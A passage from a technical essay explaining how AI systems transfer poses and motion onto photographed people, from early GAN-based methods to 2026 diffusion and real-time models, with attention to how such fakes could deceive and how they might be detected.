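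The top scores differ too little to mean much, partly because the tests may not match. Gong and colleagues used a cleaned version of DeepFashion with 18,252 images. The test set-up can change a score more than years of research do. For example, Zhu and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.773 for PATN on square images, while the table gives 0.671. The square images are wider and probably contain more plain background, which is easy to get right. None of the three recent papers compares pose transfer with a general image editor, which needs only a typed request.

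A slightly wrong face also has little effect on the scores, because the face covers few pixels. This matters for deception, since viewers use the face to recognise the person. *Pro-Pose* adds separate scores for how well the face matches and how closely the body follows the requested posture.

Human judgements are more direct. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 volunteers one second per image to say whether it was real. The volunteers accepted 36 percent of the fashion pictures from Zhu's newer system as real, against 15 percent for Ma and colleagues' system in an earlier study. They accepted 80 percent of the real fashion photographs, so they could still mostly tell the difference. They couldn't with the tiny surveillance pictures, accepting 70 percent of the generated ones and 66 percent of the real ones, so low resolution was already enough to hide the forgery in 2021. In Gong and colleagues'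 study, 50 volunteers accepted 58.5 percent of JCDM's images as real.

### Asking the woman to turn round

Suppose someone gives a pose transfer model the photograph of the woman in the street, taken from the front, and a skeleton of a person facing away. The photograph shows the colour of her hair and jacket, but the model has to invent the rest, including whether her hair is tied back and whether the jacket has a hood, a seam or a slogan between the shoulders.

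Older systems often filled the gap by copying. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, two of them put the front of a patterned T-shirt on its back. DAC-Pose tries to avoid this by first estimating which way each skeleton faces from the spacing of the eyes, ears and shoulders. A language model, GPT-5.5, then writes a description of what the newly visible parts probably look like, and the image generator uses it. In another test, the person in the source image wore a black jacket with white hearts, open over a white shirt. Without the written description, the system drew the open jacket and white shirt on the person's back, but with it, the system drew a closed back with hearts.

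This is a better guess, but it may still be wrong. Someone who owns the jacket might know that the hearts are only on the front. *Multi-scale Attention Guided Pose Transfer* (Roy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) defines pose transfer as probabilistic image generation, which fits this case well because many different backs are compatible with one front. A system also has to guess when the source image cuts a person off at the waist. In Yang and colleagues' examples, one system turned long trousers into shorts, and others added handbags that were not in the source image.

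The finished picture doesn't show which parts the model copied and which it invented. A model trained only on reconstruction would leave the back of the jacket blurry, which a viewer could take as a warning. Adversarial training removes the blur because the discriminator penalises it wherever it occurs, so the stitching can look as crisp on the invented back as on the real front. Anyone who checked the invented parts for a tattoo or a team logo would see only the model's prediction.

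A second photograph, taken from behind, largely solves the problem. JCDM accepts several views of a person for this reason.

### Why a video made this way flickers

A five-second video at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, which Zhu and colleagues' system could make in about two seconds. But if the woman keeps her back to the camera and a pose transfer model makes each frame separately, the model guesses the back of her jacket 120 times, with nothing to keep the guesses consistent from one frame to the next.

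The guesses differ partly because a diffusion model starts from random noise, which can lead to a different jacket each time. A user can reuse the same noise for every frame, and some GANs, including Ma and colleagues', use none. But the skeleton still changes from frame to frame, and even a small change can alter a seam.

Small inconsistencies between frames add up quickly. In a hypothetical five-second clip with 119 steps from one frame to the next, a seam that visibly jumps in only 5 percent of the steps would jump about six times, which most viewers would notice.

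Gong and colleagues observed the underlying problem in still images, where colours, textures and small details differ between views of one person if a model generates each view separately. Their system, JCDM, generates the views together, with layers that compare them during generation. Adding those layers to an earlier version of the system lowered its FID from 7.9 to 6.9.

Ordinary pose transfer scores don't measure flicker. When Shi and colleagues added random errors to FashionPose's keypoints, SSIM fell only from 0.7603 to 0.7568. But SSIM compares each output with its own target photograph, so the score can be high even if a seam moves from one image to the next.

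### What false stills can do

A forger who only wants a still image can ignore flicker, make many versions and publish the best one. Pose transfer could give a politician a raised arm that looks like a salute, or show someone kneeling. Viewers may then imagine an event around that single image.

Most of the false stills in the news in November 2026 were simpler. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, found many accounts on X posting altered photographs of celebrities. The alterations made people look very thin, much larger or pregnant, or replaced a water bottle in someone's hand with a cigarette. Captions added stories about illness, break-ups and affairs. The motive seems to be money, since most of the accounts were verified and X pays verified accounts when their posts spread. Tech Times UK's *Fake AI Photos of Callum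 Turner With Dua Lipa* (2026) reports that accounts also used AI to remove the clothes of male celebrities in genuine paparazzi photographs.

Harrison Dupré thinks these edited photographs convince people because so much of the original remains. She doesn't mention pose transfer, and most of her examples wouldn't need it, since changing a person's size or swapping a bottle for a cigarette can leave the posture as it was. One picture of the singer Miley Cyrus was a face swap that put her face on a photograph of the actress Lena Dunham. For another, the forger took a real photograph of Cyrus kissing her fiancé and replaced him with an unknown woman, but left his clothes unchanged. Some other pictures show celebrities embracing people they may never have met. Those might have required new postures, but Harrison Dupré doesn't say how they were made.

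Even the use of AI can be hard to establish. Pictures of the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos with a new head of hair spread on X at the start of the month. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) concluded that someone had altered a 2023 photograph with AI, citing a detection program that rated the image 99.9 percent likely to be AI-generated. 凤凰网's *贝索斯和斯坦森突然“长出浓发”* (2026), which reported on an investigation by the American technology site The Verge, was more cautious. The Verge's reporter found no digital watermark or record of origin that would show which software had made the edit, and couldn't confirm that it was generative AI. But she found the original photographs within minutes, using a reverse image search and matching the clothes and the background, and they showed that the hair was fake. Some users had apparently believed it was real, though nobody measured how many.

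A reverse image search is much less useful when no original exists. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, examined pictures that appeared to show Donald Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course. Two free detection websites classified them as real, but the pictures carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools, and the woman's face didn't match the assistant's. Novak warns that a watermark doesn't prove a scene is false, because people also use AI for small edits to genuine photographs, as a congressman had recently done to hide family pictures in the background of one.

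A still made by pose transfer would fall between these cases. The source photograph exists, and the clothes in it should match the fake, so an investigator could search for the original. But the outline of the body would differ, and a forger could also replace the background.

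## Motion transfer: one person's movement on another person's body

Motion transfer has to reproduce a whole recorded movement on a body that may be taller, broader or further from the camera than the driver's. Most systems do this in five steps, though the newest ones merge some of them. With the woman in the street and the stranger's dance, the steps are:

1. The software reads the driving video and finds the dancer in each frame.
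2. It extracts the movement, usually as one skeleton per frame.
3. It retargets the movement, so that the skeletons fit the woman's proportions and her place in the picture.
4. It renders the woman in each posture, taking her face, clothes and street from the photograph.
5. It keeps the frames consistent with each other.

An error in an early step usually carries through to the end. For example, fast dancing blurs the footage, and Xue and colleagues note that the blur makes it harder to read the dancer's pose precisely.

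### A separate model for every person

The dancing system by Chan and colleagues could animate only the person it was trained on, so animating someone else meant filming and training again. They filmed each person with a fixed phone camera for 8 to 30 minutes at 120 frames a second and trained on the first fifth of the footage, or about 11,500 to 43,000 frames. A detector turned each frame into a stick figure, and the generator learned to rebuild the frame from it. After training, the generator could draw that person from anyone's stick figure.

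The people they filmed had to avoid loose clothing and tie up long hair, because a stick figure doesn't capture clothing or hair. But the method didn't require a cooperative subject. *Dance Dance Generation* (2019) describes a similar system that learned a person's appearance from a single video, several minutes long, taken from a site like YouTube.

Chan and colleagues' retargeting moves and resizes each stick figure to fit the person being animated. Without this adjustment, a driver who is taller in the frame would make that person too large for the room, and perhaps leave them floating above the floor. The software uses the driver's ankles to estimate how far away the driver is, because feet lower in the picture are closer when the camera is fixed and the floor is flat.

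Let $y$ be the average position of the driver's ankles in a frame, in pixels from the top edge. Let $s_{\text{close}}$ and $s_{\text{far}}$ be the driver's ankle positions at the closest and farthest points of the dance, and $t_{\text{close}}$ and $t_{\text{far}}$ the same for the person being animated. The new ankle position is

$$y' = t_{\text{far}} + \frac{y - s_{\text{far}}}{s_{\text{close}} - s_{\text{far}}}\,(t_{\text{close}} - t_{\text{far}})$$

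and the stick figure's new size, as a multiple of its old size, is

$$c = c_{\text{far}} + \frac{y - s_{\text{far}}}{s_{\text{close}} - s_{\text{far}}}\,(c_{\text{close}} - c_{\text{far}})$$

Here $c_{\text{close}}$ is the animated person's height divided by the driver's when both are at their closest, and $c_{\text{far}}$ is the same ratio at their farthest. Height means the distance from nose to ankles. Take these invented measurements:

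| Measurement in pixels | Driver | Person being animated |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle position, closest | 480 | 450 |
| Ankle position, farthest | 400 | 410 |
| Height, closest | 360 | 270 |
| Height, farthest | 300 | 240 |

The two ratios are 270/360 = 0.75 and 240/300 = 0.8. When the driver's ankles are at 440, the driver is halfway between the farthest and closest positions. The new ankles therefore go at 430, halfway between 410 and 450, and the scale is 0.775, halfway between 0.8 and 0.75. If the driver's raised wrist is 400 pixels above the ankles, the new wrist is 400 × 0.775 = 310 pixels above the new ankles, at 120.

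The formula treats a jump as a step backwards. If the driver jumps 40 pixels straight up from that spot, the driver's ankles are at 400. The formula takes this as the farthest position and puts the animated person's ankles at 410. The animated person rises only 20 pixels, when a jump in proportion to the body would be 31. The formula also scales the whole body by a single factor, so it can't correct for a driver with unusually long arms. Chan and colleagues list differences in limb length and camera position among their system's limitations.

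To steady the video, they generated frames in pairs. In their tests, viewers found the result more realistic than separately generated frames 58.5 percent of the time. Viewers were evenly split on one of the five people filmed. He flickered in the separately generated video, but the paired frames had faults in the texture of his loose shirt.

A second generator worked only on the face. It took a 128-by-128-pixel square around the nose and produced a correction, which the software added to the first generator's output. Viewers preferred the version with this face network only 53.9 percent of the time. Other faults came from pose detector errors or gaps in the training footage. Handstands, for example, could go wrong if the footage never showed the person upside down. Chan and colleagues released a detector for their own fakes along with the system.

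### From one picture, by moving its pixels

The next systems were trained once on many people and could then animate someone not in the training data from a single picture. Their main technique was warping, which bends the source image into the new pose and fills in whatever is missing.

Liu, Piao and colleagues (2019), in *Liquid Warping GAN*, fit the SMPL body model to both people, which gives pose values $\theta$ and shape values $\beta$ for each. The software then computes a third body,

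$$M(\theta_{\text{driver}},\ \beta_{\text{source}})$$

with the driver's posture and the photographed person's build. SMPL's surface has the same points for everyone, so the software can work out which pixel of the photograph shows the same part of the body as each pixel of the new picture. It bends the photograph accordingly.

Three networks do the remaining work. The first fills in the background behind the person. The second reconstructs the original photograph, so it has to retain information about the clothes, colours and face. The third draws the person in the new posture, and several of its layers receive the second network's internal features, warped to match that posture. The finished frame is $AP + (1-A)B$, where $P$ is the drawn person, $B$ is the background and $A$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1.

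For training and testing, Liu and colleagues filmed 30 people in 103 outfits, producing 241,564 frames. The system worked at only 256 by 256 pixels, but a later version, *Liquid Warping GAN with Attention* (2020), reached 1,024 by 1,024. It could combine several source pictures, and a short round of extra training improved its results for people unlike those in the original data.

Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues (2020), in *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation*, used neither a body model nor a ready-made pose detector. Their network learns its own keypoints from unlabelled videos of one kind of object, such as faces or human bodies. In training, it rebuilds one frame of a video from another using only ten keypoints and a description of how the picture changes around each. To keep the keypoints stable, the training also distorts an image in a known way and penalises keypoints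 that fail to move with the distortion.

For each pixel of the new frame, the model has to find the place in the source image to copy from. Near keypoint $k$ it uses the approximation

$$T_{S\leftarrow D}(z) \approx T_{S\leftarrow R}(p_k) + J_k\,\bigl(z - T_{D\leftarrow R}(p_k)\bigr)$$

$S$ is the source image and $D$ is a frame of the driving video. $R$ is an imaginary reference posture that the software never draws. It lets the network analyse $S$ and $D$ separately, and $p_k$ is the keypoint's position in it. In this invented example, the driver's forearm points straight up, while the photographed person's forearm points to the right:

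| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | A pixel in the driving frame | (150, 100) |
| $T_{D\leftarrow R}(p_k)$ | The keypoint's position in the driving frame | (150, 120) |
| $z - T_{D\leftarrow R}(p_k)$ | The step from the keypoint to the pixel | 20 pixels up |
| $J_k$ | A 2-by-2 matrix that turns, stretches or skews that step | A quarter turn clockwise |
| $T_{S\leftarrow R}(p_k)$ | The same keypoint's position in the source image | (100, 200) |
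| $T_{S\leftarrow D}(z)$ | The place to copy from | (120, 200) |

The software finds the pixel 20 pixels up the driver's forearm and copies it from 20 pixels along the photographed person's forearm. Without $J_k$, it would copy from (100, 180), which is above her arm and probably shows the street. An earlier system, Monkey-Net, had this weakness because it tracked only where each keypoint went. The matrix is

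$$J_k = \left(\frac{d}{dp}T_{S\leftarrow R}(p)\Big|_{p=p_k}\right)\left(\frac{d}{dp}T_{D\leftarrow R}(p)\Big|_{p=p_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The right-hand factor undoes the local turning and stretching in the driving frame, and the left-hand factor applies the turning and stretching in the source image. Each keypoint has two coordinates and four matrix entries, so ten keypoints describe a frame's movement with 60 numbers.

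The approximation holds only near a keypoint, so another network assigns each part of the picture to a keypoint or to a still background. It also outputs an occlusion map, which marks the areas that the source image doesn't show and the generator must fill in. On tai-chi videos, viewers preferred the results to Monkey-Net's 80.6 percent of the time.

The background option assumes a still camera. According to *Motion Representations for Articulated Animation* (2021), even slight background movement made the model place several of its ten keypoints on the background, leaving fewer for the person. The whole approach also worked poorly for large turns, because bending a picture of someone's chest can't produce their back.

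### Diffusion models

In *Animate Anyone*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2023) adapted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to animate a person from one picture. *Avatar V* (2026) credits them with establishing the design that supplements such a model with a reference network for appearance, a pose guider for posture and temporal layers for consistency between frames.

The reference network is a near copy of the U-Net that removes the noise. Earlier systems often summarised the source image with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP takes pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels and mostly records what they show, so its summary may include a striped shirt but lose the pattern of the stripes. The reference network instead passes detailed features to the U-Net's attention layers. It adds little computing time because it runs once per video, whereas the U-Net removes noise from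 every frame in 20 steps.

The pose guider is much smaller, with four layers that shrink the stick figure to the size of the latent. The software adds the result to the noise, so the position of each limb guides the generator from the first step. The temporal layers compare each spot in a frame with the same spot in the clip's other frames.

Hu and colleagues first trained the model to generate single frames. They then froze everything except the temporal layers and trained those on 24-frame clips. The training set had only 5,000 video clips, which was enough because Stable Diffusion could already generate images of people and clothes. For retargeting, they rescaled the driver's skeleton to roughly the length of the photographed person's.

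*Wan-Animate* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds on Wan, Alibaba's general video model, which had already learned how one frame follows another. A model designed for still images lacks this ability until engineers add it. *Wan-Animate* keeps stick figures for the body but not for the face, because facial landmarks lose subtle expressions. Instead, the software crops the driver's face from each frame, compresses it to a short list of numbers, and feeds them into eight of the model's 40 layers.

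Cheng and colleagues retarget motion limb by limb. If the woman's upper arm measures 60 pixels in her photograph and the driver's measures 80, the software multiplies the driver's upper-arm length by 0.75 in every frame. But if her arm points partly towards the camera in the photograph, it might measure only 30 pixels, and her upper arms would be half their proper length throughout the video. To avoid this, the researchers can use an image editor to redraw both people with their arms stretched out sideways, and measure the limbs in those images.

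Wan-Animate also has a replacement mode, which puts the photographed person into the driver's footage. The background is real footage, as in a face swap, but the software generates the entire person. An extra module adjusts the person's lighting to match the scene. Cheng and colleagues advise against retargeting in this mode, because changing the length of an arm could move a hand off the cup it was holding. Without retargeting, though, someone whose build is very different from the driver's may come out deformed.

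The model makes long videos in segments of 77 frames and starts each new segment from the last one or five frames of the previous one. This joins the segments smoothly, but a detail that isn't visible in those frames can still change when it returns.

The Kling Team's *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026), published in March by the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes the system behind Kling's motion transfer tool. The system represents the movement of the body, the face and the hands separately, because a leg must stay stable through a large swing, while a finger or an eyebrow may move by only a few pixels. Training combines the three representations in stages, so that a shrug, a smile and a wave stay coordinated.

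The Kling Team also trains the system to separate the movement from the driver's physical build, an approach it calls identity-agnostic learning. Another module records what an action means, for example that it is a clap or a facepalm. This helps because the same joint angles don't always produce the same action on another body. If an adult covers their face with a hand, copying the angles onto a child with shorter arms and a relatively larger head could leave the hand beside the nose.

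The Kling Team trained a second model to reach similar results in far fewer denoising steps. This and some other speedups made generation more than ten times faster. The company gives only an outline of the design, so outsiders can't check how much each part contributes. In the company's own preference test, viewers rated the results above Wan-Animate's.

### Why the driver's build shows through

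A dancer's recorded movements also contain information about the dancer's body. If software transfers a short woman's movements to a tall man but keeps her limb lengths, he looks shorter in the resulting video. Liu and colleagues found that three earlier keypoint-based systems made this error. The problem still exists in commercial tools. In one of the Kling Team's comparisons, ByteDance's competing product Dreamina changed a child's limb proportions.

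Inaccurate body proportions spoil the character for a filmmaker. They can also expose a forgery, because people who know the victim may notice the wrong shoulders or height even if the face is right.

The main cause is how engineers train these models. Videos of two people making exactly the same movement are very rare, so engineers usually train on frames from a single video, much as they use pairs of photographs for pose transfer. The driver and the photographed person are therefore always the same person during training, so any clue about build in the skeleton is correct and the model learns to rely on it. When a user later supplies a video of someone else dancing, the clue is wrong, but the model still relies on it.

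The usual test also misses this problem. Cheng and colleagues measured Wan-Animate's picture quality by having it rebuild videos from their own first frames. A system that copied the driver's build perfectly would do well on this test, because the driver is also the person in the first frame. Only a test in which the two people differ can reveal the problem, and Cheng and colleagues also ran one with human judges.

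Retargeting the skeleton is the most direct remedy, but it depends on accurate measurements. Siarohin and colleagues describe another remedy, relative transfer, which applies only the driver's movement since the first frame of the driving video. If the driver's hand has risen 50 pixels, the photographed person's hand rises 50 pixels from wherever it was. This preserves the photographed person's shape, but both people must start in similar postures. Otherwise, a driver who starts with their arms down and raises them could push someone whose arms are already up into an impossible position. Siarohin and colleagues used relative transfer for faces and fashion videos. For the tai-chi videos, which had the most complex body movement, they copied absolute positions, accepting that the result would take on the driver's proportions.

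A 3D body model should help, since it stores build separately from posture. Liu and colleagues' system keeps the tall man tall. But Cheng and colleagues chose not to give their generator pictures of an SMPL body, because the generator can learn to copy the body's outline from them. The separation therefore helps only if the software replaces the driver's shape values with an accurate estimate of the photographed person's before drawing the body.

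Engineers can also remove clues about the driver's identity before they reach the generator. Wan-Animate compresses the driver's face heavily and, during training, randomly changes its size and colours. *One-to-All Animation* deals with mismatched framing, such as a portrait cut off at the waist paired with a driver visible down to the shoes. It hides parts of the source image during training, so that the model learns to invent the missing parts of the body instead of stretching the visible ones to fit the skeleton.

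The most thorough remedy is to create the missing training data. *SCAIL-2* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used existing motion transfer systems to make a synthetic version of each real video, with a different character performing the same movement. It then trained a model to produce the real video, using the synthetic one as the driving video. The driver and the result therefore have different bodies, and the model always learns to produce real footage, even though its input is synthetic. The approach works to the extent that the synthetic character has a different build. If the older system carried over some of the original person's build, the driving video again contains clues to the body the model must produce.

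Training data made with older systems also passes on their other mistakes. Yan and colleagues found these most obvious in the fingers. For a final round of training, they made pairs of videos and ran one version of each through the pose detector and generator an extra time, which made its hands slightly worse. They then trained the model to prefer the better version.

### Doing without a skeleton

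SCAIL-2 takes the driving video as input, so it doesn't depend on a pose detector. This helps most when two people dance together, because their stick figures overlap and a flat drawing doesn't show whose arm is in front. SCAIL-2 in effect uses coloured masks to match each person in the driving video to a person in the picture. In Yan and colleagues' own feature comparison, it handles several interacting characters, while Kling's tool doesn't.

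Wang and colleagues took the same approach in Wan-Animate-2, released in August, and also trained it on pairs that the previous Wan-Animate generated. To save computing power, the model uses only one frame of the driving video, the matching one, for each frame it generates. This loses little, since the two people should be doing the same thing at the same moment. A user can also ask for another camera angle in words, such as "right 60-degree view". The model learned this from scenes that a game engine rendered from 48 directions.

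Wan-Animate-2 is probably the strongest rival to Kling-MotionControl published since March. In Wang and colleagues' blind test, viewers preferred it to the first Wan-Animate in over 70 percent of comparisons and mostly rated it equal to Kling's system, so it seems to have caught up with Kling. The difference for misuse is that Wang and colleagues promised to publish the main model's weights, which would let people run it on their own computers without having to get past a company's checks.

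DisMo goes further and tries to represent movement separately from any particular body. Ressler-Antal, Fundel and colleagues (2025), in *DisMo*, train two networks together. The first watches a video and produces a short code $m_t$ for each moment. The second receives one frame $x_t$ and its code, and has to produce the frame a little later, $x_{t+\Delta t}$. In symbols, it learns

$$p(x_{t+\Delta t} \mid x_t,\ m_t,\ \Delta t)$$

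The frame $x_t$ already shows the person, the clothes and the room, and the code is too small to hold a picture, so the most useful information it can contain is what changes. The first network receives the video with altered colours and a different crop or rotation, the same for every frame, so that details of appearance or position in the code would not help predict the real frame.

Ressler-Antal and colleagues tested whether DisMo's codes still revealed who was moving, using recordings of five actors performing the same five actions. A simple classifier identified the actor from the codes 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The same classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time when it used the internal features of VideoMAE, a general video model. The action could still be recognised from DisMo's codes 90.7 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that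 the codes leave out most of the actor's appearance, although five actors is a small group and a more powerful classifier might find more.

Ressler-Antal and colleagues define movement as independent of posture, so DisMo can transfer a person's movement to an ape or a cartoon character, which have no matching skeleton. This also makes it less suited to copying a dance step for step, because a code that ignores posture is unlikely to record the exact position of each finger. Wang and colleagues say that compressed motion codes in general lose subtle expressions and complicated hand movements. Ressler-Antal and colleagues compared DisMo with four general methods for transferring movement between videos, not with systems specialised in people. Viewers rated DisMo the most realistic by a wide margin, but slightly preferred one of the others for how well it transferred the movement.

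Other learned codes also transfer poorly between bodies. *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026) tested several models on animated characters. The best model scored 0.46 when transferring body movement to an unfamiliar family of animals, but none scored above 0.20 when transferring it to humans. The gap remained after the researchers redrew all the human characters from the same side as the animals, so the camera angle didn't cause it.

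*Motion4Motion* (2026) describes a method that needs no training of its own. The method transferred a fox's walk to a giraffe and, more relevant to deception, a complex dance to still portraits of public figures.

### Motion transfer in real time

Warping systems could already run in real time, but they produced visible faults when the posture changed a lot. Diffusion models produced better-looking video but were far too slow for real-time use. In August 2026, two systems built on versions of Wan brought diffusion up to roughly the speed of live video.

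Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report 19.6 frames a second for *LiveAnimate* on two H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. Wang and colleagues report 24 frames a second for Wan-Animate-2-Lite, on four processors and at a modest 400 by 720 pixels. Both systems reduce denoising to three steps. An ordinary video model generates all the frames of a clip together, so the first frame can depend on the last, but a live system can't use movements that haven't happened yet. Both systems therefore generate a few frames at a time, based only on what came before.

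Small errors accumulate when each group of frames builds on the previous one. Both teams trained their models to handle these errors by making them continue from their own imperfect output, or from clean video with realistic errors added.

LiveAnimate also partly solves the problem of keeping the invented back of the woman's jacket the same on every turn. Storing every frame would soon take too much memory, so the software permanently keeps the first group of frames and a store of five others, chosen to cover postures as different as possible. Before it generates new frames, it compares the incoming skeleton with those in the store and retrieves the closest match. When the dancer turns round again, the model can refer to the jacket it drew last time. However, the store stops changing after the first 20 groups, so a posture that first appears later is never added.

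LiveAnimate's picture quality hardly changed during a three-minute test, scoring 4.05 in the first 30 seconds and 4.03 in the last minute. LiveAnimate took about four minutes to make the video, slightly slower than real time at 25 frames a second. The offline systems in the comparison took between two and five hours to make the same video.

Motion transfer can run at a high frame rate and still lag behind the driver. Wan-Animate-2-Lite reads the driver's video in groups of eight frames. At 24 frames a second, each group takes a third of a second to record, and processing adds to the delay. A viewer of a live stream wouldn't notice this, but someone on a video call might, particularly if the voice arrived before the gesture.

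### What the user has to supply

The table compares Chan and colleagues' system with the general systems of 2026, such as Wan-Animate-2 and Kling-MotionControl.

| | 2018–2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's appearance | 8 to 30 minutes of filming | One picture |
| The movement | A clip of one dancer, filmed with a fixed camera | One clip |
| Training for each new person | Yes | No |
| Clothes and hair | Close-fitting clothes, long hair tied up | Whatever the picture shows |

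The clip that supplies the movement was easy to find even in 2019, since any suitable dance video from the internet would do. But the user also needed several minutes of clear footage showing the target's whole body in many postures, which exists for performers and some politicians but not for most private individuals. Now a single full-body photograph can be enough, and one exists for almost everyone.

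## Motion generation: movement that nobody performed

In motion generation, the user doesn't supply a driving video. To make the woman in the street walk up to a door and knock, someone gives the software her photograph and a sentence, and the model has to work out every step and swing of the arm. (The term here means generating the video, not just a moving skeleton.)

### One request, many correct videos

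The sentence "she walks up to the door and knocks" doesn't specify which foot she starts with, how many steps she takes, which hand she uses or how often she knocks. Ten such choices with two options each would allow $2^{10}$ = 1,024 different videos that all match the description.

This defeats the simplest way of training a model. Suppose the training clips show people who start in the same posture and then step either left or right, with equal chance. Let $y$ be +1 for a step to the right, −1 for a step to the left and 0 for standing still. A model that has to give a single prediction $p$ has an average squared error of

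$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p+1)^2 = p^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $p = 0$.

| Prediction | Error if the person went right | Error if the person went left | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Step left | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stand still | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model therefore learns to predict standing still, which nobody in the training clips did. Always stepping right would match half of the clips, but its average error would be twice that of standing still. More clips wouldn't help, because their average would still be zero. In a real system, averaging joint positions gives a stiff figure that barely moves, and averaging pixels gives two faint pairs of legs.

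The remedy is a model that samples. It takes random numbers as an extra input and returns one complete possibility each time. In the toy case, it would step fully left on about half of its runs and fully right on the others. It also needs a different training objective, because its average squared error against the recorded clips would be 2, the same as if it always stepped right. In a GAN, the discriminator supplies that objective. No real clip shows a person standing still, so the discriminator soon learns to reject that answer. But a GAN can still suffer mode collapse, which in this case could mean always generating a step to the right.

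Diffusion models are a more puzzling case, because they do train on squared error. They avoid the problem by making the prediction many times, at different levels of noise. If $x_t$ is the noisy version of the step and $\bar{a}_t$ has the same meaning as before, the prediction with the smallest squared error is

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar{a}_t}\;x_t}{1-\bar{a}_t}\right)$$

For a noisy value of 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 at step 500 of the noise schedule described earlier. That is almost standing still, because with so much noise the value could have come from a step in either direction. At step 100 the formula gives 0.99, almost a full step to the right. Generation runs from high noise to low, so the model's first predictions are near the average. The random noise then tips the value to one side, and each later prediction moves it further that way. A different starting noise can produce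 a step to the left.

In their survey of human motion generation, Zhu and colleagues distinguish regression models, which map an input directly to one movement, from generative models, which learn the whole range of possible movements. They also describe an older method, the motion graph, which needs no neural network. Software cuts recorded movements into pieces, links postures that fit together and takes a random walk through the links. The resulting sequence is assembled from real performances, but perhaps nobody ever performed it in full.

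### MoCoGAN: one code for the person, another for the movement

Tulyakov, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *MoCoGAN*, split the random input of a GAN into two parts. The content code $z_c$ determines what is in the video, and the motion codes $z_m^{(1)}, z_m^{(2)}, \dots$ determine how it moves. Frame $t$ is

$$\tilde{x}^{(t)} = G\!\left(z_c,\ z_m^{(t)}\right)$$

*Conditional MoCoGAN for Zero-Shot Video Generation* (2021) explains that the system draws $z_c$ only once per video but uses a new motion code for every frame. A recurrent network produces the motion codes, carrying information forward from earlier steps. Without that information, each frame could show an unrelated posture. Running the network for longer produces a longer video.

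The training videos have no labels separating content from motion. The content code stays the same throughout, so any movement has to come from the motion codes. One discriminator checks whether a single random frame looks real. A second checks the whole clip, so it can penalise a shirt that changes colour halfway through.

A user who keeps $z_c$ and draws new motion codes gets the same person doing something else. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) describes a version in which the user can also choose an action from a fixed list that includes walking and jumping. But $z_c$ is a list of random numbers, so the user has no practical way to specify a particular person without the variant that starts from a photograph.

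### Generating the skeleton first

Two-stage systems, such as the one by Taghipour and colleagues, generate a skeleton sequence from text and then render it with a motion transfer model. The simplest input is an action label such as "walk", "kick" or "throw". Zhu and colleagues note that labels make the task easier because they are few and each has a clear meaning, while full sentences can also describe speed, direction and destination.

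The text that controls the act goes only to the skeleton model, which receives no information about the victim. The rendering model then adds the victim's identity from the photograph. A forger could therefore use one skeleton sequence for ten different people. All ten would move in exactly the same way, which an investigator could notice by comparing the videos. The skeleton also has its own limb lengths, so the retargeting problems of motion transfer remain.

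Some models generate motion from music instead of text. *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), an article by The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, mentions two dance models from 2022, Bailando and Stanford's EDGE. It reports that EDGE could produce long breakdancing sequences from five seconds of music and video. A song sets the tempo and perhaps the mood, but many different dances fit it, so these models face the same one-to-many problem.

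The invented movements still derive from real ones. According to The Markup, researchers got plenty of examples from YouTube and TikTok videos without having to put dancers in sensor suits. Zhu and colleagues warn that poses estimated from ordinary video contain more errors than those from motion capture, and a skeleton model trained on such poses can learn the errors.

### Video models that never draw a skeleton

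The large video models generate video directly from the user's inputs, so the user gets no skeleton to inspect or correct. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer that takes text, images, sound and video as input and produces video with sound.

Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, a guide for developers, shows how users can control identity and action separately. Users tag an uploaded picture as the opening frame or as a reference for how a person looks, then describe in ordinary words what the person does. The description can include times, for example walking for the first three seconds, then turning round, then running. Users can also supply both an opening and a closing frame, and the model generates the movement between the two postures.

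In Google's guide, a short reference clip shows the model what a person or object looks like, and the action still comes from the text prompt. Other models also accept clips as a guide to movement. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the announcement of Seedance 2.5, lists motion references among the model's strengths. The model accepts up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten sound clips at once and generates up to 30 seconds of video in one pass.

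Gemini Omni Flash can also continue an existing video, ten seconds at a time, up to a total of 40 seconds. It uses the last ten seconds of the original as context, and Google says the model edits some of the original's final frames to hide the join. If the original was real footage, no clean cut would therefore separate the recorded part from the generated part.

### Speech, gestures and avatars

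A voice recording determines most of the lip movement, but many different gestures could accompany it. A model that predicted the average movement could therefore do fairly well on the lips while the hands hovered in front of the chest. This is why software that turns speech into gestures needs to sample from the possible gestures, even when it doesn't need to sample lip movements.

Google now offers this kind of synthesis to ordinary customers. PPC Land's *Google Vids gains Gemini Omni editing and avatars for paid users only* describes how a user uploads a selfie and a short voice recording, then types a message. The software returns a video of the user speaking the message, with any gestures generated by the model.

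The same kind of avatar can do much more than talk. In *I Cloned Myself With Gemini’s AI Avatar Tool*, Rogers made two ten-second clips of himself, one singing to a dinosaur in San Francisco and one surfing under the Golden Gate Bridge. He found that the man in the video looked and sounded just like him. A selfie shows little below the shoulders, so most of the moving body in the surfing clip was a guess. Viewers who don't know the person well would still have little reason to doubt it.

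| Design | What controls the identity | What controls the act |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoGAN, original version | A random content code | Random motion codes, sometimes with an action label |
| Skeleton first, then picture | A photograph, used only for rendering | Text or music, used only for the skeleton |
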